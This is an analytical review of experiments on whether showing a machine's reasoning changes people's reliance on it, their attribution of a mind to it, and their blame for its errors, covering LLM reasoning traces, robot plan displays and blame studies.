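With explanations, the user makes 2.6 more wrong decisions in every hundred cases, because she accepts five more bad recommendations and rejects only 2.4 fewer good ones. A researcher with only the questionnaire would still call the explanations a success.

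The general rule is short. Let *p* be the share of advice that is right, *h* the share of right advice the user accepts, and *m* the share of wrong advice she accepts. Then

share of good outcomes = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *m*).

With *p* at 0.8, right advice is four times as common as wrong advice. An explanation therefore reduces bad outcomes overall only if acceptance of wrong advice rises by less than four percentage points for every point gained on right advice. In the example, it rises by more than eight. This rule assumes that all bad outcomes are equally bad. If accepting a wrong drug delivery does more harm than refusing a right one, the limit is below four points.

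With explanations, the user is much less able to tell good advice from bad. The gap between her acceptance rates for right and wrong advice fell from 30 points to 8. Relying on the aid too much does not alone explain her worse results, because accepting all of its advice would give her 80 good outcomes, the same as she got without explanations and more than she gets with them.

The students choosing vehicles in Western Australia did better than this imaginary user. With the fuller display, they accepted more of the right advice (a difference of 0.70 standard deviations among those without confidence labels) and rejected wrong advice about as often as without it. That is a clear gain by the rule above, but it came from overriding the software less. The display also made the software's errors detectable. For instance, when the software failed to account for a patch of rain, its graph had no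 rain symbol. Students also learned after every mission whether the advice had been right. They still caught no more of the errors, and they became more inclined to agree with the software in general.

One possible reason is that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of research on explanations, describes an experiment in which people appeared to do this instead of judging each explanation on its content. When the model's predictions were wrong, they performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. If people read explanations this way, an empty explanation could raise trust ratings as much as a good one.

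Some designs seem to avoid the problem. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations of where and why the AI might fail helped people more than general descriptions of its reasoning. It also cites Buçinca and colleagues, who reduced overreliance by making people engage with an explanation before they decided. Both approaches require some effort from the user, and neither is meant to increase her trust in the system.

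### Language models that show their reasoning

Atf and Lewis focused on systems that do not generate text. Experiments since then have begun to test how reading a language model's reasoning affects whether people accept its answer.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. For each candidate, they made an initial decision, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then made a final decision. One group saw only a spinner with the words "AI is thinking", while a second also read a short version of the model's reasoning and a third read a long version. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the model both saw ratings of education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating of personality fit, which mattered more than either of the other ratings,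 and the researchers told them that the model did not have it.

| Final decisions that agreed with the model | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same information as the model | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Extra information the model lacked | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |

Chen, Gao and Liang call this agreement trust, but it is reliance. Showing the reasoning increased reliance most in the second half, when people had better information than the model and the most reason to overrule it. The length of the reasoning made no difference. The extra rating improved accuracy in all three groups, by 18.2% without reasoning, 16.2% with the short version and 15.0% with the long one. The smaller gains with reasoning may partly reflect higher starting accuracy, because reasoning had slightly improved accuracy while people and the model shared the same information.

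The experiment does not isolate what people did with wrong recommendations. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, come closer. They recruited high school graduates and gave each of them eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, had answered four of the problems correctly and four incorrectly. Participants had to judge each answer, and they earned a small bonus for every correct judgment. There were five versions of what they saw, with 25 people assigned to each. The paper's accuracy figures imply the following rates:

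| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

According to the abstract, written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and only reading arguments for and against the answer helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. The reported results are more favorable to the model's reasoning. Compared with people who saw only the answer, those who read the reasoning accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and only 2 points more of the wrong ones. They judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same share as people who read arguments for and against, while people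 who saw only the answer judged 53.8% correctly.

Each rate in the table comes from about 100 judgments, so a difference of less than about 14 points between two rows could easily be chance. None of the changes in the acceptance of wrong answers is that large. The one-sided argument looks the most worrying because acceptance of wrong answers was 5 points higher with it, but the experiment is too small to establish that this increase is real. This argument is also the furthest from the model's actual reasoning, because a different model wrote it afterwards to defend the answer.

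Half the answers were wrong by design, far more than a current frontier model would get wrong on problems like these. Outside the laboratory, people will see fewer errors and may look for them less carefully.

An experiment with easier, general-knowledge questions gives more support to the worry. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, according to the summary by Palod and colleagues. People relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

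Visible doubts in a model's reasoning can have a similar effect. In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of layouts for displaying a model's reasoning, some participants became more doubtful after reading repeated hesitations and self-checks. But most said they felt more confident because they could follow how the model had reached its result. The questions were so easy that people judged at least 16 of 18 answers correctly with every layout, so the study can't show which reaction led to better judgments.

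A language model's written reasoning, with its hesitations and self-checks, reads much more like someone thinking aloud than the bar graphs in the vehicle experiments do, so it is closer to the hospital robot's reason screen. Chen, Gao and Liang compared written reasoning with a loading spinner, and Palod and colleagues compared it with an answer alone and with other prose. Neither experiment included a mechanistic explanation of the same decision, such as a table of the factors and their weights, so the extra agreement could have come from the information in the reasoning or from the impression that the model had thought the problem through.

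## Whether seeing a system's reasoning leads people to attribute a mind to it

People who accept a language model's answer because it seems to have thought the problem through are treating it as having a mind. The second premise of the trust-and-blame argument is that showing a system's reasoning encourages this. The evidence is mixed. People often describe machines in terms of goals without having seen any reasoning, so showing it has less room to increase that tendency. Some displays of goals or plans seem to make people more likely to attribute a mind to the system, but the experiments are small and their results uneven. Telling people that a robot has no thoughts or feelings makes them less likely to attribute a mind to it, at least among children.

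### Reasons, causes and the intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. An engineer who takes the physical stance toward the hospital's delivery robot bases predictions on voltages and friction. A technician who takes the design stance assumes that the robot works as its makers intended, and predicts that it will divert whenever a door sensor stops sending a signal. A nurse who takes the intentional stance assumes that the robot wants to deliver its drugs and believes ward 4 is locked, so she can predict that it will try somewhere else without knowing anything about sensors or software. As Páez describes this stance, she attributes to the robot the mental states that would be rational for it to have, given its behaviour, context and needs.

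Knowing a driver's goal helps people predict the driver's behavior because goals tend to stay the same when circumstances change. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver who intends to go home and takes another road when the usual one is closed. Someone who knew the goal would predict that the car would end up at the driver's home, while someone who knew only the usual route might not.

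Páez doubts that people attribute mental states by assuming rationality. When a man does something he knows is bad for him, people may explain it by attributing an irrational desire to him. Systems trained on biased data are not reliably rational either. But the premise requires only that people attribute beliefs and goals to machines, however they come to do so.

Malle's research on how people explain behaviour shows why displaying a system's reasoning might matter. People explain an act they consider intentional by citing the agent's reasons, as in "She opened the window because she wanted some air." They explain unintentional behaviour by citing causes, which can operate without the person's knowledge, as in "She sneezed because of the dust." De Graaf and Malle argued in 2017, in a passage that Páez quotes, that autonomous systems almost always show some signs of intentional agency, such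 as planning and initiative. Once people regard a system as an intentional agent because of those signs, they will explain its behaviour as they would a person's.

A display of goals and priorities makes signs of a mind easier to see. If a screen shows a robot ranking several aims and dropping one for another, the robot appears to be choosing. A message such as "Door sensor returned no signal" gives only a cause. Many displays can be read either way, because a ranked list of goals is also part of the software. An engineer can read it as a description of the mechanism, and a nurse can read it as a list of what the robot wants.

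### A robot with its plan on display

*Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) used a display of this kind. The robot, R5, was a small, cheap machine on tracks that moved around a pen looking for people. Its software had six "drives", ranked by priority, including "Protect Motors", "Detect Human" and "Roam". Each drive took over when its conditions were met, unless a higher-priority drive interrupted it. The display showed the drives as a diagram and highlighted the active ones.

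In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot online. The video included the display for 23 of them. The researchers matched the two groups as closely as they could, giving priority to gender and the number of programmers. Everyone then described in their own words what the robot was doing and why, and answered yes or no when asked if it was thinking. A researcher who did not know which video each person had seen scored the descriptions for accuracy.

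In the second experiment, 55 adults at a science centre in Bristol watched the robot in person. The researchers switched the display on for some periods and off for others over three days.

| | Video, no display | Video with display | In person, no display | In person with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 22 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
| Accuracy of description (0 to 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
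| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Rated intelligence (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

In both experiments, people who saw the display understood the robot much better but did not rate it as significantly more intelligent. In the video experiment, 15 of the 23 people who saw the display said the robot was thinking, compared with 8 of the 22 who did not. Wortham and colleagues had instead expected a clearer view of the machine to make people less inclined to describe it in human terms.

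The result for "thinking" is fragile. Wortham and colleagues report a p-value of 0.050, right at the usual significance threshold, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives about 0.08. In the museum, the difference was only 9 percentage points and could easily have been chance (p = 0.5). The paper's abstract accordingly reports the link for only one of the two conditions.

In the two experiments combined, 30 of the 50 people who saw the display (60%) said the robot was thinking, compared with 21 of the 50 who did not see it (42%). The difference is 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 37 points. An experiment would need roughly 120 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. At most, the two studies suggest that the display probably didn't make people less likely to see the robot as thinking and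 may have made them more likely to.

A less cautious popular account from the World Economic Forum (2016) describes the people who saw the display as "twice as sure" that the robot was thinking. But the question was yes or no, so the answers do not measure how sure anyone was.

### What "thinking" meant

The people who said yes may not have been attributing beliefs or goals to the robot. "Thinking" can mean conscious thought, working something out before acting, or simply processing information, as when people say a chess program is thinking during its turn. The display showed the robot's software at work, so viewers who used the word in this last sense had more reason to say yes, even if they hadn't changed their minds about what kind of thing the robot was.

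Wortham and colleagues similarly suggest that the number of planning steps on the display may have surprised people, who tend to assume that moving around a room is easy. They also suggest that people reserve "intelligent" for conscious decisions, which would explain why the ratings of intelligence did not rise along with the answers about thinking. They add that the ratings may be middling just because people are unsure what "intelligence" means.

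People separate thinking from feeling when they judge other machines. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, had 529 people rate the mental capacities of ChatGPT and other beings. Participants rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking, but below adults. For experience, they rated it below everything except robots. A person could therefore say that R5 was thinking and still be confident that it couldn't feel pain or pleasure.

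Participants' descriptions of the robot are better evidence of whether they attributed goals to it than their answers to the yes-or-no question. Several people with science or engineering degrees wrongly suggested that it was mapping the room, looking for certain colours or aiming for a spot in a picture. They were mistaken about the goal, but they all attributed one to the robot. People who watch a machine move seem to look for its purpose whether or not anyone shows them its plan. The display may have done more to correct participants' ideas about the robot's goal than to make them think it had one.

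### Robots that speak their plans

A robot can also announce its plan aloud. *The Muttering Robot* (Wortham and Rogers, 2017) found that this improved people's understanding about as much as the visual display had, and had no significant effect on their emotional response.

In larger online experiments reported in Wortham's 2018 doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds*, people who watched a video of the talking robot became much more confident that they understood it. But the accuracy of people's descriptions did not exceed 59% in any of the thesis's experiments. Wortham suggests that talking robots may deceive people more easily than silent ones.

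R5's announcements described its plan, but other researchers have built robots that appear to think aloud. Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues proposed in *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Trust and Anthropomorphic Cues in Human-Robot Cooperation* (2021) that a robot that talks to itself might gain more trust by becoming both more transparent and more human-like. They saw people attributing a mind to the robot as a benefit of transparency, rather than the risk it is under the trust-and-blame hypothesis.

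In one experiment of this kind, 51 people laid a virtual table together with Pepper, a humanoid robot. With 33 of them, Pepper also talked to itself in a different voice while its lights changed colour. If a participant asked it to put the knife on the wrong side, it might ask aloud whether the person was testing it and say that it didn't want to disappoint him. This self-talk is very close to the hospital robot's reason screen.

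Ratings of how alive the robot seemed rose from 3.20 to 3.76 out of 5 among people who heard the self-talk, but only from 3.46 to 3.51 among people who did not. Ratings of its intelligence also rose with the self-talk and fell slightly without it. Human-likeness ratings rose more with the self-talk, but the difference was not significant. Trust rose by nearly nine points in both groups, so the self-talk made little difference to it.

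Two things weaken this as evidence for the second premise. The people who heard the self-talk started with lower ratings on both measures, so some of the rise may have been regression toward the mean. The self-talk was also chatty and sometimes sarcastic, while Pepper's ordinary speech was formal. A robot that made the same jokes without revealing any reasoning might have seemed just as lively.

### Purposes people supply themselves

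Gyevnar and colleagues studied how people explain a self-driving car's behaviour when the car gives no explanation itself. Fifty-four people each watched seven short animations of traffic seen from above. The researchers called the blue car in the animations a "self-driving car" for half of them and a "car" for the rest. For each animation, people wrote down what the blue car did, why it acted as it did to reach its goal, what had influenced it, and what changes to the scene would have made it act differently. Another 382 people then rated the explanations.

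People mentioned goals and intentions as often when writing about a self-driving car as when writing about an ordinary one. Even when asked only to describe what happened, they used phrases such as "in order to" or "waited to" in 138 of 361 descriptions (38%). Raters tended to give higher ratings to explanations that they thought referred more to the car's goals, desires or intentions, and this judgment predicted their ratings better than any other feature the researchers measured.

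Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that people readily take the intentional stance toward autonomous vehicles, but some details of their method make that conclusion less secure. They told the writers the car's goal beforehand, which invites talk of goals. They also counted "need to" and "have to" as signs of purpose, though "the car had to slow for the bend" attributes very little purpose to the car. They allow, as Páez does, that people may talk this way for convenience.

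The link with trust is also weaker than it looks. Raters said whether the explanation would let them judge when to trust the car and when not to, which is closer to a judgment about calibration than a report of how much they trusted it. They rated explanations from writers asked about influences on the car as highly as those from writers asked about its goal. A designer could not infer from this that replacing a mechanistic explanation with one about goals would make people trust a car more.

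The experiment matters to the second premise mainly because people talked about the car's purposes without seeing its reasoning. If a nurse already thinks that the delivery robot is trying to get to ward 4, a screen confirming this may change little. In the linear model of the argument, *a* is how much a display adds to attributed intentionality, and it could be small because people already attribute so much without one.

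### Telling people that a robot has no mind

Some kinds of transparency clearly make people less likely to attribute a mind to a system. In *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020), 144 Dutch children aged 8 and 9 spent about 12 minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot that played a guessing game, told a story and danced. An experimenter interrupted 14 times. For half the children, she explained which human psychological capacities the robot lacked. After the story, for example, she told them that someone had put it into Nao's computer beforehand. For the other half, she talked about something unrelated, such as the dragons and witches in fairy tales. The robot did and said the same things for everyone.

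| Rating | Unrelated remarks | Told what the robot lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like mental capacities (1 to 5) | 3.53 | 1.60 |
| Alive (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| Closer to a human (1) or a machine (9) | 5.03 | 6.00 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 4.33 | 3.89 |
| Closeness (1 to 5) | 3.89 | 3.75 |

The fall in attributed mental capacities was very large, about 3 standard deviations. But van Straten and colleagues point out that the questions closely matched what the experimenter had just told the children, so some children may have been repeating it. When the children placed the robot on a scale between a human and a machine, the difference was about 0.6 standard deviations, which is probably a better guide to how far their view of it had changed. Trust fell by about the same amount, but closeness did not fall significantly.

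In two later experiments, the robot made the disclosure itself. *Transparent robots* (2023) studied 276 children aged 8 to 10, who met a robot that either told them it was a machine without human psychological capacities or did not. The disclosure lowered both trust and closeness, and a reduced tendency to see the robot as human-like statistically explained part of the effect. Van Straten, Peter and Kühne studied 168 children. A robot's description of itself made it seem less similar to the child, and showing the children that a person was operating the robot made it seem less autonomous and less human-like, but neither changed trust.

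If attributing a mind to a robot makes children trust it, telling them the truth about the robot may lower that trust. This would be a different drawback of transparency from extra blame. It is unclear how far this applies to adults, who already know more about machines.

### Whether the kind of explanation explains the difference

One simple reading of these results is that reason explanations increase the attribution of a mind and mechanistic explanations reduce it. The first claim has some support. Pepper seemed more alive when it talked about what it wanted. *Effects of Transparency in Humanoid Robots*, a pilot study by Mellmann, Arbuzova and colleagues (2024), found signs that people attributed more agency to Pepper when it displayed its goals. R5's drives, with names like "Protect Motors", may have had the same effect on the people who watched the video.

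There is much less support for the claim that mechanistic explanations reduce the tendency to attribute a mind to a system. The experimenter who talked to the children about Nao told them that the robot had no mind, rather than explaining a decision by citing sensors or rules. Van Straten and colleagues review earlier studies that gave children more purely mechanical information, which changed little. Children who had watched someone program a robot and had heard how it worked still attributed feelings and free will to it. Van Straten and colleagues suggest that children see no contradiction in people building and controlling a robot that has a mind.

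Showing children the human operator did make a difference, perhaps because it gave them another mind to credit with the robot's behaviour. A readout from a door sensor doesn't give the nurse another mind to credit, so the nurse can read that the sensor returned no signal and still think the robot drew the wrong conclusion from it.

Páez argues that seeing a robot's software discourages people from attributing a human-like mind to it, and he cites the display that Wortham and colleagues built as support. Their results do not support this view. In both experiments, more people said the robot was thinking when they could see its software at work, though the increase was slight in one and substantial in the other. Páez could reply that "thinking" in the thin sense is not a human-like mental state. Settling this would require asking participants about the robot's beliefs and desires, which neither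 experiment did.

In *Here's Looking at You, Robot* (2023), people debated a moral dilemma with a robot. When a screen gave them additional information, they rated the robot as more competent but did not attribute more of a mind to it. Many described the robot as making its moral decisions intentionally, and they paid attention to its gaze and speech.

A robot's appearance can matter too. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) treats human-like looks and movement as prompting people to attribute human mental capacities. In a demonstration in Wortham's thesis, people rated a robot as more intelligent and likeable when it wore a bee-like cover, although it behaved almost identically. The appearance of the hospital's robot could have more effect than the wording on its screen.

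Changing a few words may not be enough to change whether people attribute a mind to a system. Stone gave people news stories that described language models either in human terms or as computation, and found no effect on the mental capacities they attributed to the models. In an online study of a robot that gave medical recommendations, making its speech more human-like did not seem to change how people saw it. But a more sustained presentation can have an effect. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that short videos about what language models are affected the mental capacities people attributed to them.

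A direct test would give one group a reason explanation and another a mechanistic explanation of the same decision, then measure the beliefs and goals each group attributed to the system. None of these experiments did this. In Gyevnar and colleagues' data, 73% of the explanations people wrote combined at least two kinds, which suggests that reason and mechanistic explanations would be hard to keep separate. A sentence such as "The car saw the crossing and stopped to let them pass" gives both a cause and a purpose.

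### Language models, minds and trust

People can attribute minds to language models with little or no display of reasoning. The *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cite research in which 67% of the people surveyed attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT after interacting with it. According to the proceedings, such attributions might lead people to rely too much on a model's advice and emotional support.

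Whether people trust a system more when they attribute a mind to it seems to depend on which mental capacities they attribute. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) distinguished intelligence, such as reasoning and planning, from experience. People who attributed more intelligence to a model took more of its advice, while those who attributed more experience to it took, if anything, less.

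Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, found a similar separation across more than 2,000 interactions. People found models more human-like and more trustworthy when the models seemed warm or seemed to understand the user's point of view. Models that seemed competent also earned more trust, but people did not find them more human-like. These effects were stronger in conversations about personal topics, such as relationships.

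A display of reasoning could therefore raise trust by making a model look competent, without making it seem more like a person. In that case, the trust half of the hypothesis would not depend on its second premise. But reasoning and planning are also the capacities that matter most when people attribute intentionality, so people might still blame a model as an agent if it looks competent because it seems to plan well. The findings on advice are correlational, so they do not show that a designer could increase people's trust by getting them to attribute a mind to a model. In *Here's Looking at You, Robot*, too, changes in the mind people attributed to the robot correlated with their trust in it, but the additional information on the screen did not correlate with trust.

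### Whether designers should encourage it

Páez sees a conflict between transparency and encouraging people to attribute mental states to machines, but is not sure how often people really do so. Most studies ask people directly, and a question such as "Does the robot want to help?" can lead them toward an answer. Brain imaging has not settled the matter. Some studies found that human-like robots engaged the brain regions people use to interpret one another's intentions, and others found that artificial agents did not.

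Páez's main objection is that a mental explanation may make people feel they understand a machine while its real process stays hidden. He discusses "AI rationalization", in which software explains an action as a human might have explained it, without trying to represent how the system actually made the decision, and he writes that "in a sense, we have created lying robots". The method's designers accept less accuracy in return for explanations that are quick, intuitive and satisfying.

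Páez would let designers weigh the usefulness of such explanations against the risk of error. Someone who uses a companion robot may not need to know how it chooses its words, but telling a developer what the robot "wanted" doesn't help them repair it. He argues that in law, finance and medicine, the reasons a system gives must match the process behind its decisions. The hospital's reason screen would fail that test if "I believed the door was locked" were only friendly wording, but it might pass if the sentence reliably corresponded to a state of the robot's software.

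Papagni is more willing to accept talk of intentions, because ordinary users cannot follow the workings of a complex machine and treating it as if it had intentions may be the only practical way for them to understand and predict it. He defends this only if users are also shown how the machine's makers designed it and what it can do. A hospital could meet that condition by letting the nurse tap "I believed the door was locked" to see that the sensor had returned no signal.

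A British research council published a similar position in 2011, in a set of principles for robotics. Under the fourth principle, robots are manufactured artefacts, nobody should design them deceptively to exploit vulnerable users, and "their machine nature should be transparent". According to the longer text that Páez quotes, a robot may sometimes give the impression of real intelligence, as long as anyone who owns or interacts with it can find out what it really is. The principle therefore doesn't forbid the reason screen, but the hospital would have to make the truth about the robot easy to find.

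Bryson helped write the principles, but her work with Wortham and Theodorou complicates them. Their display of the robot's workings helped people understand it better, but more of them may also have believed it was thinking. The World Economic Forum's account calls this encouraging because it suggests that a robot can be openly a machine and still engage people. Someone worried about misplaced blame could find it discouraging, since making it clear that a robot is a machine would not guarantee that people treat it as one.

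These positions mostly assume that machines lack minds. Few people would dispute this for a delivery robot, but it is more contested for language models. *Deflating Deflationism* (Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "inflationists", who think that at least some attributions of mental states to these models are warranted, from "deflationists", who are more sceptical and often warn of misplaced trust. The paper criticises arguments meant to debunk such attributions. If some of the attributions are correct, a model that reports a belief might be giving an accurate explanation, and the designer would need to make sure that the report matches the belief.

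## Whether attributing a mind raises blame

The third premise of the trust-and-blame argument is that people blame a machine more for its mistakes when they attribute beliefs to it, whether or not it has any. Experiments moderately support this. People blame machines somewhat more when the machines seem autonomous, capable or aware of a risk. But making a machine seem human does not reliably increase blame, and in two experiments it was associated with less. The premise also does not explain how attributing intentionality to a machine could raise blame for an error, since a machine seldom appears to have made an error on purpose.

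### From a late antibiotic to blame

The Path Model of Blame, the core of the 2014 theory by Malle and colleagues, is a series of questions that people settle on the way to blaming someone. For the delivery robot that left ward 4's drugs at ward 6, the nurse might answer them like this:

| Question | The nurse's answer |
|---|---|
| Did something happen that violated a norm? | Yes. A patient got an antibiotic forty minutes late. |
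| Did an agent cause it? | Yes, if the robot counts as an agent. |
| Did the agent bring it about intentionally? | No. |
| If intentional: did the agent's reasons justify it? | (Does not arise.) |
| If unintentional: should the agent have prevented it? | Yes. Delivering drugs on time is the robot's job. |
| If unintentional: could the agent have prevented it? | Perhaps, if it could have checked the door. |

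If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the process ends without blame. Blame also requires that the norm apply to the agent, and that the agent be able to understand norms, remember them and adjust its behaviour to them. Many people would decide that a delivery robot doesn't meet these conditions, and any "blame" they still reported would only identify the robot as the cause.

If people think the agent caused the harm intentionally, they consider its reasons. For example, self-defence can justify hurting someone, while wanting money for drugs makes a theft look worse. If they think the harm was unintentional, they ask whether the agent should have prevented it and whether it could have foreseen and prevented it. They blame the agent only if they believe or assume that both answers are yes.

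People don't always work through the questions one at a time, according to Malle and colleagues. Someone who hears about a school shooting answers most of them at once. The evidence for the steps is uneven. Many studies show that people blame intentional harms more than unintentional ones, and children understand the difference by about the age of five. Few studies have varied obligation, because most use stories in which the agent obviously had one. One exception, by Hamilton in 1986, found that people in higher positions have stronger obligations to prevent bad outcomes and attract more blame for them. Creyer and Gürhan studied whether the agent could have prevented the harm, and found that people blamed a driver more for a freak accident when something drew their attention to a precaution, putting on seat belts.

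### Blame for errors nobody intended

A robot can seem to act intentionally without seeming to intend the harm that results, so the greater blame that intentional acts attract does not support the premise. The nurse has no reason to think that the robot delayed the antibiotic deliberately, since the reason screen gives avoiding a delay as the robot's goal. The harm therefore still counts as unintentional in the model, and the robot's apparent goals cannot raise blame by making the harm look deliberate. If she judges the diversion as an intentional act in its own right, the robot had a fairly good reason for it, which should lower blame.

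Attributed intentionality could still raise blame by changing her other answers. It could make the robot seem more like an agent subject to norms, and more able to prevent the error. "Door sensor returned no signal" describes a fault the robot apparently could not have helped, whereas "I believed the door was locked" suggests that it jumped to a conclusion it might have checked. A robot that seems to understand what its deliveries are for may also seem to owe the patients more care. Malle and colleagues note that knowing about a risk can itself create an obligation to guard against it.

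The robot could also seem reckless, meaning that it knew of a substantial risk and went ahead anyway. The reason screen gives little evidence of this. A forecast such as "Ward 4 drugs likely to be 30 to 50 minutes late", displayed before the robot sets off for ward 6, gives much more. Although the forecast doesn't mention beliefs or goals, it could make the robot look worse than the reason screen does, because it shows that the robot had the information and still diverted.

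A stated belief can also work as an excuse. People who sincerely thought a door was locked did not foresee the harm caused by the open door, and others usually blame them only if they should have known better. The same sentence on the screen could therefore raise or lower blame, depending on whether the nurse takes it as a sign of carelessness or an honest mistake.

### Robots that know about a risk

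Experiments on recklessness come closest to testing these routes. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart gave 347 people a story about Jarvis, a robot that manages potato fields for a farming company. Jarvis is aware of a 20% chance that a new fertilizer will pollute the groundwater, and uses it anyway. The researchers described the robot in one of three ways. The simplest version had concepts such as "potato", "dollar" and "yield", but not "pollution" or "human health". A more capable version had those last two concepts as well, could hold a conversation, and formed hypotheses about what people were thinking. The most capable version had also learned something like emotions, for instance by associating "distress" with a low battery.

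People were much less inclined to say that the simplest robot knew it was putting people's health at risk, and they blamed it less. The robot's capacities accounted for about 35% of the variation in ratings of its knowledge and 13% of the variation in blame. The analogue of emotions made no significant difference to either. People judged the use of the fertilizer about equally wrong in all three cases, which fits the distinction Malle and colleagues draw between calling an act wrong and blaming whoever did it.

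Kneer and Stuart conclude that people start to blame a robot once it can think about other minds. But the more capable robot in their experiment also had the concept of human health, and a robot without that concept can hardly know that it is endangering anyone's health. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effects of these two abilities. People did blame the robot more when its description suggested that it could understand the harm it might do. The statement "I believed the door was locked" does not suggest such understanding, because it does not mention a patient.

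In another experiment, Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, varied the robot's knowledge directly. The 513 participants read about Jarvis, who was described as an employee, a company or a robot. Jarvis either knew or did not know that the fertilizer pollutes groundwater, and people either did or did not fall ill. Knowledge accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame, and the kind of agent for only about 4%. The effect of knowledge did not differ reliably between the robot and the other two agents.

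Stuart and Kneer also checked whether people were speaking figuratively when they said that a robot knew something. On a single screen, participants rated statements that Jarvis knew, that Jarvis "knew" in quotation marks, that Jarvis had information, and that Jarvis was aware. If participants had meant "knew" only figuratively, they should have preferred the more cautious wordings for the robot, but they did not. This is evidence against the suggestion that saying a robot knows something is like saying "the printer wants paper". But half the participants had just read the sentence "Jarvis knows this" in the story, so they may have agreed that the robot knew only because they had read it there.

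Participants blamed the robot less when its action made people ill than when rain diluted the fertilizer and nobody suffered. If this result held up, it would be a problem for the trust-and-blame hypothesis. Stuart and Kneer suggest that after real harm people want to find a human who can take responsibility. The evidence for the difference is thin, with p-values of 0.047 when the robot knew of the pollution and 0.078 when it did not. In the experiment with three versions of the robot, the outcome had no significant effect on blame.

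Many other studies compare a machine with a human who does the same thing. Awad and colleagues found similar blame for a self-driving car and the person acting as its secondary driver. Hong found that people blamed AI drivers more than human drivers for the same accidents, perhaps because they sympathise with a human. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of attributing a mind, because replacing a person with a machine also changes how much sympathy people feel, what they expect and which obligations they think apply. Isolating it requires comparing how much people blame the same machine when they see more or less of a mind in it.

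### Autonomous robots and ordinary machines

Dawtry and Callan (2023) made such a comparison in *Hazardous machinery*. In their first two experiments, each participant read eight short accounts of accidents, four involving an "autonomous robot" and four involving a "machine". In one, a rod that the robot or machine was moving along a production line impaled a worker's shoulder. The two versions of each accident differed only in the label, and neither included anything about the machine's choices or internal states.

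In their third experiment, people read about an armed military robot with either more or less sophisticated abilities. During a raid on a compound, the robot fired its gun in circumstances the story left unclear, and a wounded girl later died. People rated agency and blame on scales from 1 to 7.

| Comparison | Participants | Extra agency attributed | Extra blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Autonomous robot" against "machine" | 145 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
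| The same, second experiment | 143 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| More against less sophisticated military robot | 282 | 1.09 | 0.58 |

All the differences in blame were statistically significant, though average blame for even the more sophisticated military robot was 3.53, below the middle of the scale. These results support the premise best, because people blamed the "robot" more although the industrial accidents were plainly unintended.

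In the first experiment, the label raised blame by a total of 0.29 scale points, about half of it through attributed agency under the linear model of the argument. The label raised attributed agency by 0.27 points, and each further point of agency was associated with 0.57 points more blame, so this route contributed 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.15. The other routes contributed 0.14.

Some of that half may reflect how the questions were worded. One agency item asked whether the robot could influence the outcome of situations, which is close to asking whether it could have prevented the accident. That fits the Path Model well, but it means people could score high on "agency" without attributing beliefs or goals to the robot. One of the three blame items asked whether the robot caused the accident, so the scores mix blame with causation. The military experiment left that item out and still found a difference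 in blame.

The military experiment has a different weakness. The sophisticated robot had better sensors and worked with less human oversight, so people could reasonably expect it to avoid shooting a civilian even if they didn't think it had more of a mind. Its abilities raised attributed agency by 0.99 standard deviations and blame by 0.33. If the whole effect on blame came from the increase in attributed agency, each standard deviation of agency would add about a third of a standard deviation of blame.

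That ratio gives a rough estimate of how much blame a display might add. In the two experiments by Wortham and colleagues combined, people who saw the robot's plan on a screen were more likely to say it was thinking, a difference equivalent to about 0.4 standard deviations. If "thinking" meant the same as agency, the display would add about 0.4 × 0.33 ≈ 0.13 standard deviations of blame. A study would need around 900 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. The true effect could easily be smaller, because many people may have meant only that the robot was processing information.

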